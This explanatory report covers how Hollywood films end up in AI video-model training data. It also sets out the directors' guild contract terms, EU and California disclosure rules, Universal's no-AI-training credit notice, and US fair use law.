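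Still, the clause leaves the guild better off. AI companies and studios have no general duty to publish their licences, so the guild might otherwise learn of a deal from a press release, or not at all. Once notified, the guild can tell the directors whose films are included in the deal. The studio will badly want to work with some of them again, so their complaints may carry more weight than the guild's. If the studio's position is that directors should get nothing, someone from the studio also has to explain why at the meeting.

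The guild also has a precedent for gaining more later. Before 2023, directors who worked on programmes made for free streaming services with advertising had no guaranteed minimum pay, creative rights or residuals. The 2023 contract gave them all three on high-budget scripted programmes, with residuals of 2% of the company's gross receipts from such services. In a hypothetical deal at the same rate, a studio that licensed 1,000 films for AI training for $100 million would owe $2 million, an average of $2,000 per film for the director and the directorial team to share. Few directors would feel compensated by that if AI products replaced some of their work. But if the guild secured a percentage early, the payments would grow with the market, and it could try to raise the rate in later contracts.

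The studios' refusal to negotiate over hypothetical deals makes some sense, because nobody knows what a fair rate for training would be. A percentage set too high might discourage licences that would have paid everyone something. But the directors face the same uncertainty, and the studios could have accepted a low provisional rate or promised to negotiate one once their training income passed a certain level. Leaving the rate open suits the studios better, since they keep the whole fee until one is agreed.

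The guild had other expensive demands. Its health plan was on course to run out of reserves in 2030, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, and the studios agreed to raise their contributions from 11.25% of members' pay to 14%. No published account shows that the guild gave up a share of training fees in exchange. But a union can push only so many costly demands at once, and members would have noticed losing their health cover much sooner than missing a payment from a licence that no studio had yet signed.

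The notices could matter most in the next round of bargaining. The writers' contract ends on 1 May 2030 and the directors' two months later. If studios have licensed many films to outside AI companies by then, the guilds will know about those deals and may know the prices, and the studios will no longer be able to call such deals hypothetical. If the studios have done most of their training in-house, the guilds may have received very few notices over the four years.

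## How do films end up in AI training data, and what shows that they have?

AI companies have very probably trained video models on material from studio films, but outsiders can rarely show that a particular film was used to train a particular model. Engineers cut videos into clips of a few seconds and discard most of the text that would identify the source. The disclosure rules in the EU and California don't require anyone to name films. A studio that wants to do what Nolan asks therefore first needs to find evidence that its films were used.

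### From a film to a set of clips

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the chip company NVIDIA built its video model Cosmos-Predict2.5. NVIDIA made the model for robotics and self-driving cars, but developers of other video models follow much the same steps.

NVIDIA started with more than 200 million videos, or 35 million hours, from proprietary datasets and open internet platforms. The videos averaged about ten minutes, so fewer than one in ten could have been a complete two-hour film. If films were included, they probably appeared mostly as scenes, trailers and compilations posted online.

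Software then split each video into single shots at the cuts, cropped black borders and dropped any clip shorter than five seconds. This left more than 6 billion clips of up to a minute each. A two-hour film with 1,500 shots averages less than five seconds a shot, so the five-second minimum would remove much of a fast-cut action film but keep long takes.

A series of filters then scored each clip for visual appeal and movement and removed clips with too much on-screen text, technical distortion or a video playing inside another video. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words, made the final check. About 4% of the clips passed, compared with 30% in NVIDIA's previous pipeline, leaving roughly 200 million.

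Professional film footage would presumably score well for visual appeal. NVIDIA also removed near-duplicates and kept the version with the highest resolution, so a sharp copy of a scene would replace a blurry one. But it excluded cartoons and other animation as physically unrealistic, which would rule out a Pixar film. By contrast, the public video data for *LynnReal-Omni* (2026) included animation and computer graphics, as well as story and action videos, though its developers kept only about 0.6% of the original data by storage size.

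Finally, another AI model wrote a caption for every five-second stretch, describing the main object and how it moved. Google did something similar for its video generator, using several Gemini models to write captions at different levels of detail, according to its *Veo 3 Model Card*. Such a caption might read "a man in a dark coat walks along a beach". There is no particular reason for it to mention the film's title, director or owner.

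### Where the credits drop out

A single scene posted online does not include the film's credits. If a complete film enters the pipeline, the software splits it into shots, which separates the end credits from the scenes, and the text filter then probably discards the credits.

Developers handle text overlaid on video in different ways. The pipeline in *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) detects channel logos, burned-in subtitles and promotional overlays, and drops the clips that contain them. It tries to distinguish these overlays from text that belongs to the scene, such as a shop sign. The pipeline in *MoGA* (2025) instead crops each frame to the largest area free of watermarks and subtitles, and discards the clip only if too little of the picture remains. One developer might therefore exclude a clip because it has a visible studio watermark, while another might crop out the watermark and keep the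 clip.

Engineers may do this without meaning to hide anything, since a model trained on subtitled video may put garbled subtitles in the videos it generates. But doing so would almost certainly remove the training notice in the credits of a film like *The Odyssey* before training began, possibly without anyone at the AI company having read it.

### Learning to rebuild frames from noise

The model learns by repairing clips that engineers have deliberately spoiled. They first compress each clip into a smaller set of numbers, then mix in random noise. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025) gives the standard formula:

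x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Here x_0 is the compressed clip, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set how much of each goes into the mixture x_t. The model receives the mixture, usually with the caption, and has to predict the noise.

If one number from a clip is 0.5 and the noise is −1, then with α at 0.6 and σ at 0.8, the mixture is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.5. If the model predicts the noise as −1, subtracting the scaled noise and dividing by α gives back 0.5. If it predicts −0.9, the result is about 0.37, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After a huge number of these corrections, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new video. NVIDIA used a closely related method called flow matching.

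The finished model contains no film files that a studio's expert could open. The larger version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 has 14 billion internal numbers, or about 70 for each of the 200 million clips in its main training set. That is far too few to store every clip, so most clips can leave only a faint trace in the model. A model can still store a small number of clips in much more detail.

### Leaked lists and public datasets

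The most direct evidence would be a list of what a company trained on. For film footage, the closest thing is a spreadsheet that a former employee of the AI company Runway leaked to the news site 404 Media. It labelled video channels by what the company liked about them, including "high quality scenes from movies" and "super high quality sci-fi short films", according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. This is good evidence that Runway was looking for film scenes, but the labels do not identify the films or prove that Runway trained a model on any given channel.

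Alex Reisner of The Atlantic examined more than a dozen datasets that companies including Microsoft, Meta, Snap, Tencent, Runway and ByteDance compiled or used. He found at least 15 million YouTube videos in them, according to beSpacific's *Hundreds of thousands of videos from news publishers*. Such datasets usually have the identifying details removed, but Reisner extracted the videos' unique identifiers and looked them up on YouTube, as Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) explained. A studio could use the same method to look for its trailers and for scenes that others uploaded without permission. The method would work less well for videos that YouTube has since taken down, which may include the most blatant piracy.

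Finding a video in a dataset doesn't prove that a company trained on it. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) records that The Atlantic attached this warning to its own search tool, noting that developers may leave videos out. NVIDIA's figures suggest that a ten-minute video would yield about 30 clips, of which only about one would remain if 4% survived the filters. A studio might therefore find a compilation of its films in a dataset and still not know which scene, if any, a model was trained on.

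Films also enter training data through their subtitles. Nieman Lab reported that AI developers had scraped millions of files, in more than 60 languages, from OpenSubtitles, a website that offers subtitles from DVDs and streaming services. In December 2024 the two writers' guilds sent the studios a letter arguing that they could not "stand idly by" while technology companies took whole libraries. Nolan made a similar complaint two years later. Because subtitle files contain dialogue and timings but no pictures, the scraping is strong evidence that language models have learned from screenwriters' work, but it doesn't show whether video models have learned from directors' shots.

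### When the output looks like the film

Studios usually can't see the training data, so they use a model's output as evidence of what it was trained on. In February 2026, users of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 shared clips featuring Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, and the company promised safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Disney and Universal had already used this kind of evidence in their June 2025 court complaint against the image generator Midjourney, which set pictures of studio characters beside images the software had made.

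These comparisons show that a model has learned what a character looks like, and its images of that character may infringe copyright whatever it learned from. They are much weaker evidence that the film itself was in the training data. Darth Vader appears on posters and toys, in trailers and in a lot of fan art, so a model could learn to draw him without being trained on *Star Wars* itself.

An output that matches a particular shot is better evidence. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published Midjourney images that closely resembled individual film frames. But a frame could have come from a trailer or a press photograph. To rule that out, a studio would want an output that matches the framing, lighting and background, as well as the character, of a shot never used in publicity.

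Anyone using a model's output as evidence that it was trained on a film would also need to know what the user typed or uploaded. Many video models, including NVIDIA's, accept a picture or a video as a starting point. If a user uploads a still from *Oppenheimer* and asks the software to animate it, the result will look like *Oppenheimer* even if the film was never in the training data.

If a model doesn't produce a lookalike of a film character, that proves very little about whether it was trained on the film, because a company can block requests for Spider-Man, as ByteDance promised to do, without changing what the model has learned.

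### Memorisation in image and video models

Researchers say a model has memorised training material when it reproduces that material exactly or very closely. *TACO* (2026), a study of image models, distinguishes copying a whole picture from copying part of one. Memorisation is more likely when an example is repeated in the training data or has a very specific caption. A famous shot that thousands of people have posted should therefore be more likely to be memorised than an ordinary shot from the same film, unless the developer removes the duplicates.

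A video model could copy movement as well as appearance. For example, it could reproduce the way an actor falls down a staircase while changing the actor and the staircase. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore measured content and motion separately in several openly available models. The researchers also extracted training videos from one of them, a research model called RaMViD, by letting it generate without a prompt. RaMViD had been trained on UCF-101, a collection of about 13,000 short clips of people doing activities such as sports. The result proves that video models can memorise, but it can't be used to estimate how often a commercial model does so, because any one clip is a far smaller part of a commercial model's training data.

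*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment that followed memorisation as it developed. The researchers left an existing video model, CogVideoX-2b, unchanged and trained an addition to it on a single clip. They did this separately for clips of breaking waves, an octopus, a butterfly and a spinning top, and tested each with random noise that had not been used in training. The outputs first showed a general likeness to the clip and later reproduced it. So a model can learn a good deal from a clip before it copies anything exactly, and a studio that looked only for exact copies would miss this. But the experiment forced the model to concentrate on one clip, while a company would train its model on millions.

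### Can a model recognise a film?

In *DIS-CO*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether AI models had trained on films by showing them frames from 100 films and asking for the titles. Each film supplied 100 frames of important characters and 40 "neutral" frames of landscapes, objects or minor characters, 14,000 frames in total. The researchers compared films released by the end of 2022, which the models could have trained on, with films released too recently to be in the training data.

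OpenAI's GPT-4o named the film from 33.8% of the neutral frames in the older films but only 0.2% of those in the newer ones. To test how many frames it could identify from general knowledge of the plot, the researchers also gave it written descriptions of them, and it identified 12.8% of those from the older films. When they excluded every frame the model could also identify from its description, it still recognised 22.6% from the picture.

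In a similar test on 200 images, ten people identified 19% of neutral frames from films they had seen and 2.3% from films they hadn't. Duarte and colleagues concluded that the models' training data probably included copyrighted film material.

That conclusion seems right, but "film material" could still mean trailers, publicity stills and clips in reviews. The written descriptions control for what a model has read about a film, but not for other pictures of it. The human comparison doesn't rule out this explanation either, because someone who hasn't seen a film also hasn't looked at billions of images from the internet. Older films have also had more time to spread online, and the models did better on films that earned more at the box office, which one would expect whether they had trained on the films or only on the publicity. A stronger test would use frames that had never appeared outside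 the complete film.

The study is also limited for Nolan's purposes because it tested models that interpret pictures, not models that generate video. A company may train the two on quite different data.

A low score wouldn't prove that a company hadn't trained on a film, either. GPT-4o recognised only 41% of the images in a test using COCO, a public picture collection that many developers train on. Developers can also train a model not to identify films. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model to answer "Copyrighted Content" when shown frames from *Moana*. About 500 frames were enough, and the model then gave the same answer for 62.5% of neutral frames from *The Lion King*. The training changed the model's answers, but there is no reason to think it erased what the model had learned.

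### What must developers disclose in the EU?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

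The summary is supposed to help copyright owners enforce their rights, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) doesn't require providers to disclose the specific works they used, such as films. Providers must give the amount of each type of data within very broad ranges, name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. The AI Office won't check whether a particular work was in the data.

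Even a perfect list of domains would be of limited use to a studio, because it would identify websites and not films. If the list included youtube.com, the studio would learn only that the company had taken something from a site with billions of videos. The Commission also recommends that companies answer owners who ask about domains missing from the list, but this is voluntary, and the answer would have the same limitation.

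Companies have disclosed less than the template asks for. In early 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that none of the major providers had published a summary, more than six months after the template came out. By August, their research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group's report, found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries. It also lists another 46 models that appear to need one, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, two of the best-known video generators.

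Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than a million hours of video but gives little detail about its sources. For the most relevant domains, the company lists ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". It ticked video under crawled data but not under licensed data, public datasets or user data, which suggests that much of its video came from the open web. It also mentions unspecified datasets acquired through its business, so crawling may not be the only source.

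The large AI companies are vague about video too. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes the video as "performances, video clips, and video effects". A Hollywood film could fall under any of these. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than a million hours of video, but the model produces text and learned from the video partly through transcripts and captions. OpenAI also uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude. This could keep out some stolen films, but not a scene that someone has uploaded to an ordinary video site.

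A company can give a studio more reassurance without naming the works it trained on. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its Firefly Video Model 2, reports between 10,000 and a million hours of video. Adobe says it used stock footage, purchased datasets, newly filmed material and synthetic video, and that it did not crawl the web. A studio would still have to trust that Adobe's suppliers owned the material they sold.

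### What does California require?

California's AB 2013 has required developers of public generative AI systems to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026. The law lists 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), but asks only for a "high-level" summary. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level". The law also sets no specific penalty for noncompliance, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

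The companies have used this freedom to disclose little. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and acknowledges "data that may be protected by copyright" without naming any of it. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) goes slightly further, stating that the company uses some such data "under fair use". A studio can quote that as an admission that Midjourney didn't license everything, but it can't tell from the document whether any of its films were used.

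A law that made developers answer questions about individual works would help studios much more. California lawmakers discussed the idea at a hearing in December 2025, and OpenAI's copyright policy counsel urged them not to require it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). For now, a studio that wants to know whether an AI company has copied its film usually has to sue and then ask the judge to order the company to hand over its records.

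## What does the no-AI-training notice on The Odyssey do?

The notice states that the film's owner does not allow AI companies to train on it. In the United States, this adds little to a studio's rights, because anyone who copies a film already needs permission unless the copying is fair use. A notice can matter much more in the European Union, where the law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has objected. For films online, though, software has to be able to read the objection, and a line in the credits may not qualify.

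### The wording and who wrote it

Nolan said on the podcast that the film ends with "boilerplate", or standard legal wording, stating that it "cannot be ingested and used as training data", according to *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*. The coverage gives only his description, not the text on screen. The Week (2025) lists Universal Pictures as a producer of the film alongside Nolan's company, Syncopy. Nolan was pleased to see the message, which suggests that Universal's lawyers wrote it and that he hadn't asked for it.

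The closest available guide to the wording is the notice on *The Bad Guys 2*, an animated film that Universal's subsidiary DreamWorks Animation released in August 2025. Kotaku's *The Bad Guys 2’s Credits Say The Film ‘May Not Be Used* includes the full text. The notice's first sentence reserves all rights under laws on data mining or AI training in every jurisdiction, and cites Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The second reads, "This work may not be used to train AI." The notice comes at the end of the credits, according to GamesRadar+'s *Dreamworks is fighting AI as fans find a warning at the end* (2025).

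Some reports give a different text. Glagowski (2026), on the site Nintendo Wire, quotes "the full warning" as a statement that US and foreign laws protect the film and that unauthorised copying may lead to prosecution. That is an ordinary piracy warning that doesn't mention AI. The difference matters in Europe, where an owner must expressly reserve its rights.

### What was new about it?

At least four films carried the notice before *The Odyssey* opened in July 2026, although Nolan said the message was there "for the first time". Universal introduced it on the live-action *How to Train Your Dragon* in June 2025, according to *Universal Pictures Just Added an Anti-AI Legal Warning to the End* (Shibu, 2025). *Jurassic World Rebirth* and *The Bad Guys 2* followed that summer, and Glagowski found it on *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie* in April 2026.

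Nolan probably meant that it was the first time the notice had appeared on one of his own films. Universal released his previous film, *Oppenheimer*, in July 2023, almost two years before the notice appeared on *How to Train Your Dragon*.

Universal told The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted by GamesRadar+, that including the notice worldwide "adds another layer of protection" against the theft of its films for AI training. Storyboard18's *Universal Pictures adds legal warning to films in bid to block AI* (2025) says the notice refers to the European directive only in some regions, so there may be more than one version.

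In August 2025, No Film School's *Universal Sends Clear AI Message* predicted that many other studios would adopt similar wording. All the reported examples still come from Universal and its animation companies. Under US law, a studio does not give permission for training simply by leaving out the notice.

Glagowski finds the notice "a bit disingenuous" on a film from Illumination, Universal's other animation company, because Illumination's chief executive, Chris Meledandri, described AI in 2023 as a coming wave and "another tool". But a studio can use AI tools and object to unlicensed training on its films without contradiction, much as it can buy cameras and object to people filming in cinemas.

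### Does the notice bind anyone in the United States?

A contract requires agreement, and an AI company doesn't agree to a notice just by copying the film that contains it. The US Supreme Court considered a similar notice in 1908, in *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus*. A publisher had warned in a printed notice inside a novel that any dealer who sold it for less than a dollar would infringe the copyright. Macy's sold it for 89 cents. The Court held that copyright did not include control over resale prices and that the notice could not give the publisher that control.

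Universal is in a better position than that publisher because its notice forbids something that copyright does cover. But if Universal sued, it would be suing for infringement, and the notice would not give it a separate claim.

Courts have also been sceptical of unsigned terms on the internet. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link to a website's terms did not bind a customer who had neither read them nor done anything to accept them. A notice at the end of a film is even easier to miss, and software that copies the film automatically will finish before anyone could read the notice.

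Some copies also come from people with no right to share them. TechSpot (2026) reported that a bootleg of *The Odyssey* circulated on X in July 2026. Anyone who downloaded it had made no agreement with Universal. A studio that wants a contractual ban on training would do better to put it in the terms that customers accept when they join a streaming service, although their contract would then usually be with the service rather than the studio.

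Fair use does not depend on permission either. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had parodied Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the publisher refused permission. The Supreme Court said that if a use is otherwise fair, a refusal doesn't count against it. Ignoring Universal's notice therefore doesn't weaken an AI company's fair use defense.

The notice might even help an AI company argue fair use. One of the four fair use factors is harm to the market for the work, which can include the market for licences. NYSBA's *Copyright and AI Battle for the Future* says the court gave particular weight to this kind of harm in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a case over training a legal research tool. An AI company could argue that a studio whose films "may not be used to train AI" would never have sold a licence, so it lost nothing.

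That argument is fairly weak. In 1998 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the publisher of a trivia book about *Seinfeld*, even though the programme's owner had shown little interest in publishing such books. The judges said the law must respect an owner's choice not to enter a market. Universal can also point out that its notice addresses people without a licence and doesn't prevent the studio from granting one. Still, a notice that said "not without a licence" would have avoided the problem.

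### Can it increase the damages?

In an American court, the notice is most likely to help prove that an infringement was wilful. Under section 504 of the US copyright statute, an owner that registered its film in time can ask for a sum fixed by the court instead of proving its losses. That sum is usually $750 to $30,000 per work, but it can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100 films, the maximum would rise from $3 million to $15 million. Disney and Universal are seeking up to the higher limit from Midjourney, according to the law firm Aird & Berlis.

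Lawyers saw the notice this way from the start. Bolger (2025), in *Hollywood studio issues AI ‘hands off’ warning in film credits*, reported that it was seen as "serving notice", which makes it harder to plead ignorance. An attorney quoted in The A.V. Club's *Experts say Universal's "How Not To Train Your AI" warning messages* similarly said that telling people they don't have permission has some force at trial.

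But wilfulness means the company knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. A company could know that Universal objected and still believe, on its lawyers' advice, that training was fair use. Universal would also have to show that someone saw the warning, which is hard because data pipelines usually discard the credits.

If a defendant had access to a copy carrying the film's ordinary copyright notice, the line with the © symbol, US law already gives no weight to a claim of innocent infringement. The AI notice adds evidence that the owner objected specifically to training. A letter to the company is much better evidence, because it shows who received the warning and when. According to Aird & Berlis, the studios sent Midjourney such warnings before they sued, and allege that the company ignored them.

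The notice also does not show that a company copied the film, and The A.V. Club adds that a company that trained only on publicity material might never encounter the notice.

### Removing the credits

Another American law, Section 1202 of Title 17, prohibits people from intentionally removing, without permission, the "copyright management information" attached to a work if they know or should know that this will enable or hide an infringement. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

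The definition covers a film's title, the name of its copyright owner and the names of its credited director, writers and performers. It also covers "terms and conditions for use of the work", and a notice forbidding AI training fits that description well. A company that cut the notice out of *The Odyssey* might therefore break this law. But the rest of the credits already contain protected information, so a company that removed all the credits would face much the same claim even if the film had no notice.

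The claim is difficult either way. A studio has to prove that the developer removed the information intentionally, and the developer will say that it was only making useful clips, or that a fan had left out the credits before uploading the scene. The studio also has to connect the removal to an infringement. A federal judge in California rejected a claim of this kind in June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors over language models. He had just decided that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, so the removal could not have concealed an infringement.

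Section 1203 lets "any person injured" by a violation of section 1202 sue, not only copyright owners. A director could therefore try to sue an AI company that had stripped her name from her film, although she normally couldn't sue for infringement. She would have to show a concrete injury, and in 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by two news websites against OpenAI because they had not shown one. She would also have to prove the link to an infringement, so her case would probably fail if the training was fair use.

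### The European opt-out

The reference to Article 4(3) has the clearest legal purpose of any part of Universal's notice. Article 4 of the 2019 directive creates a copyright exception for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, may copy it for this purpose and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out under Article 4(3), which removes a work from the exception if its owner has "expressly reserved" its use "in an appropriate manner".

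In the United States, a studio that says nothing about AI training keeps whatever rights it has against AI companies, but in Europe it loses the right to object if training counts as data mining.

Whether the exception covers training a generative model is still open to argument. GEMA (2023), the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, described the question as not finally settled. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, holding that the exception does not cover lyrics memorised in a model. Where the exception does apply, the opt-out can decide the case, but otherwise the notice is unnecessary because a company needs permission anyway.

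The opt-out has limits even when it works. Under Article 3, universities and other research organisations may mine works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out of that. The opt-out deals with copying for analysis, and Hahn (2025), a German copyright lawyer, distinguishes making datasets and training models from what a model later produces. If a model produced a scene from *The Odyssey*, Universal could object whether or not it had opted out.

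GEMA's members have authorized the society to declare the opt-out for them. The DGA can't easily do the same, since its members mostly have no rights to reserve.

### Are words on a screen machine-readable?

The directive gives "machine-readable means" as its example of an appropriate way to reserve rights in works that are publicly available online, but its preamble says that only such means should be considered appropriate. German law, as quoted by GEMA, requires the reservation for these works to be machine-readable. For other works, the preamble allows rights to be reserved by contract or by a one-sided declaration.

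Universal's notice should therefore be enough for a Blu-ray disc, because it is a declaration by the owner and an AI company that bought the disc would have the whole film, including the credits. Online copies are a harder case, and they are the ones that crawlers, which automatically collect material from websites, are likely to find.

The leading case on the question concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German non-profit, built a public dataset of nearly six billion image links paired with descriptions. It downloaded the images, including Kneschke's, to check that the descriptions matched. The stock agency offering his photograph prohibited automated downloading in its website terms, which were written in ordinary English.

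In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, so it didn't need to decide whether the terms were a valid opt-out, but it said they probably were. The judges thought it would be inconsistent to let developers use the exception to build software that understands language, and then excuse them from using such software to read an owner's objection.

The Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but it took a stricter view of the opt-out. It held that software must be able to process the opt-out automatically, using the technology available at the time of copying. Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably interpret such terms in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

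A studio suing over *The Odyssey* would find that test much easier to meet, because by 2026 the vision-language models that developers use on their clips could read a sentence on screen and explain its meaning. A developer could reply that a crawler can check a website's terms before copying anything, but can't read a film's credits until it has copied the film. The studio might answer that the developer should then delete the film before training on it. That seems reasonable to expect of a company that already runs every clip through several filters, but no court has settled the question for film credits.

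A scene without its credits is a harder case. Universal could argue that its reservation of rights in the film covers every part of it. The AI company would say that no machine-readable reservation came with the scene. If a fan posted the scene without permission, Universal could also say that the company never had lawful access to it. That argument is uncertain because, under the preamble, lawful access includes access to content that is "freely available online", and it is unclear whether this includes unauthorised uploads.

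### Signals that crawlers can read

Websites usually give crawlers instructions through robots.txt, a small text file that specifies which crawlers may visit which pages. A crawler can read it before copying anything, but the wording has to be right. The Dutch publisher DPG Media blocked several AI crawlers by name in its robots.txt file. In 2024, an Amsterdam court did not accept this as a valid opt-out against a news-monitoring company whose crawler was not on the list.

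The EU has favoured this type of signal. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to accompany the Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other machine-readable signals that are recognised standards or widely used. A sentence in a film's credits doesn't meet that description. The code says owners may still reserve their rights in other appropriate ways, so it doesn't invalidate Universal's notice, but a company could follow the code without checking the credits.

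Crawlers do not always obey robots.txt. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), by researchers at Duke University, tracked 130 self-identified bots on the university's websites for 40 days while varying the file's instructions. The bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2024) reported more encouraging results about training. Most AI crawlers run by large companies respected robots.txt, while most of those that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Neither study provides much evidence about crawlers that disguise themselves as ordinary visitors.

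Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, it would not protect a film, because it applies to a website and not to a work. Universal can close its own site to crawlers, but it doesn't control robots.txt on X or YouTube, where people post scenes from its films. An owner can instead add hidden data to the video file to signal that nobody may mine it. The data stays with the file, but recording the screen or converting the video often removes it.

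A fingerprint would last longer than a line in the credits because software calculates it from the pictures themselves and can use it to recognise a scene after someone has cut, compressed or renamed it. YouTube has used this method for years to find copyrighted videos. If studios supplied fingerprints of their films to a shared register, AI companies could check each clip against it before training and discard the matches. This would work even on a ten-second scene, but only if AI companies agreed to run the check or the law required them to.

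### The films without a notice

Universal's notice covers only the films that carry it, and most of the studio's library came out before June 2025. An AI company in Europe could point to the notice on *The Odyssey* and argue that Universal knew how to reserve its rights but didn't do so for *Oppenheimer*. That argument should fail in the United States.

A studio can reserve its rights in old films without changing the credits of thousands of them. In May 2024 Sony Music published a declaration opting its whole catalogue out of AI training and wrote to more than 700 companies to tell them so. A film studio that did the same would reserve its rights in both old and new films, and could later show the letters to a judge. It would still need machine-readable signals for works online.

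Directors can't enforce the notice on *The Odyssey* against Universal. The notice reserves the owner's rights against outsiders, but Universal makes no commitment in it to Nolan or the guild, so the studio could license the film for AI training and leave the notice in the credits.

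## Is it lawful to train AI on films without permission?

US courts had still not settled whether it is lawful to train AI on films without permission as of 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Judges have ruled on training with books and with legal summaries, but not on a video generator trained on feature films. They also disagree about whether competition from an AI model counts as harm to the works its developer copied, which is probably the most important issue for a studio.

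Nolan's prediction that the fair use defence will fail in the long run looks more plausible for video generators than it did in mid-2025, but it is far from certain.

### The four factors, applied to a film

Section 107 of the US copyright statute lists four factors for judges to weigh in deciding whether copying is fair use. They are the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges weigh the factors together instead of counting them, and the AI company must prove that its copying was fair.

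Suppose a company copies *Oppenheimer* to train a commercial video generator. Under the first factor, a judge would ask whether this use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. Developers have their best argument on this factor. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by a trade group for technology companies, argues that developers copy works to extract statistical patterns, a "purely computational purpose", and not to show the works to anyone. For a film, this would mean that the model learns how smoke rises or how a face looks by firelight, which nobody owns. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York accepted a related argument when it let Google scan millions of books to make them searchable.

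The studio would reply that Google's search tool didn't write books, while a video generator makes videos that people may watch for the same reasons they watch films. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair. The studio could also argue that a company that picks footage because it is well shot can't easily claim to be interested only in how smoke moves. NVIDIA's filters scored clips for visual appeal, and Runway singled out high-quality scenes from movies in a leaked spreadsheet.

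Whether the training is lawful depends a great deal on the product. A company that used the same copy of *Oppenheimer* to help a warehouse robot recognise obstacles would have a much stronger legal case, because the robot would not compete with the film for buyers.

The second factor favours the studio, since copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. It rarely decides a case.

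Under the third factor, copying an entire film counts against the company, but judges allow this if the company's purpose requires it. Both judges who ruled on books in 2025 accepted that training a language model required whole books. A video developer might find this harder to show. If it copies whole films and its filters then throw away 96% of all clips, as NVIDIA's did, it will struggle to explain why it needed any particular film.

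The fourth factor is market harm. A studio might argue that the model produces copies of its film, that the AI company avoided paying for a training licence, or that audiences watch AI-made videos instead of films. Judges readily accept that copies in the output are harmful, but they have disagreed about the other two arguments.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The only federal appeals court to have ruled on AI training and fair use sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company that had already gone out of business.

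Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court rulings. Its editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each ruling. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a cheaper rival. According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, using thousands of headnotes to frame legal questions. Each memo paired a question with passages from court rulings, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". Ross used the memos to train its software to find passages that answer a legal question. The software showed users only extracts from about ten million public rulings and wrote no text of its own.

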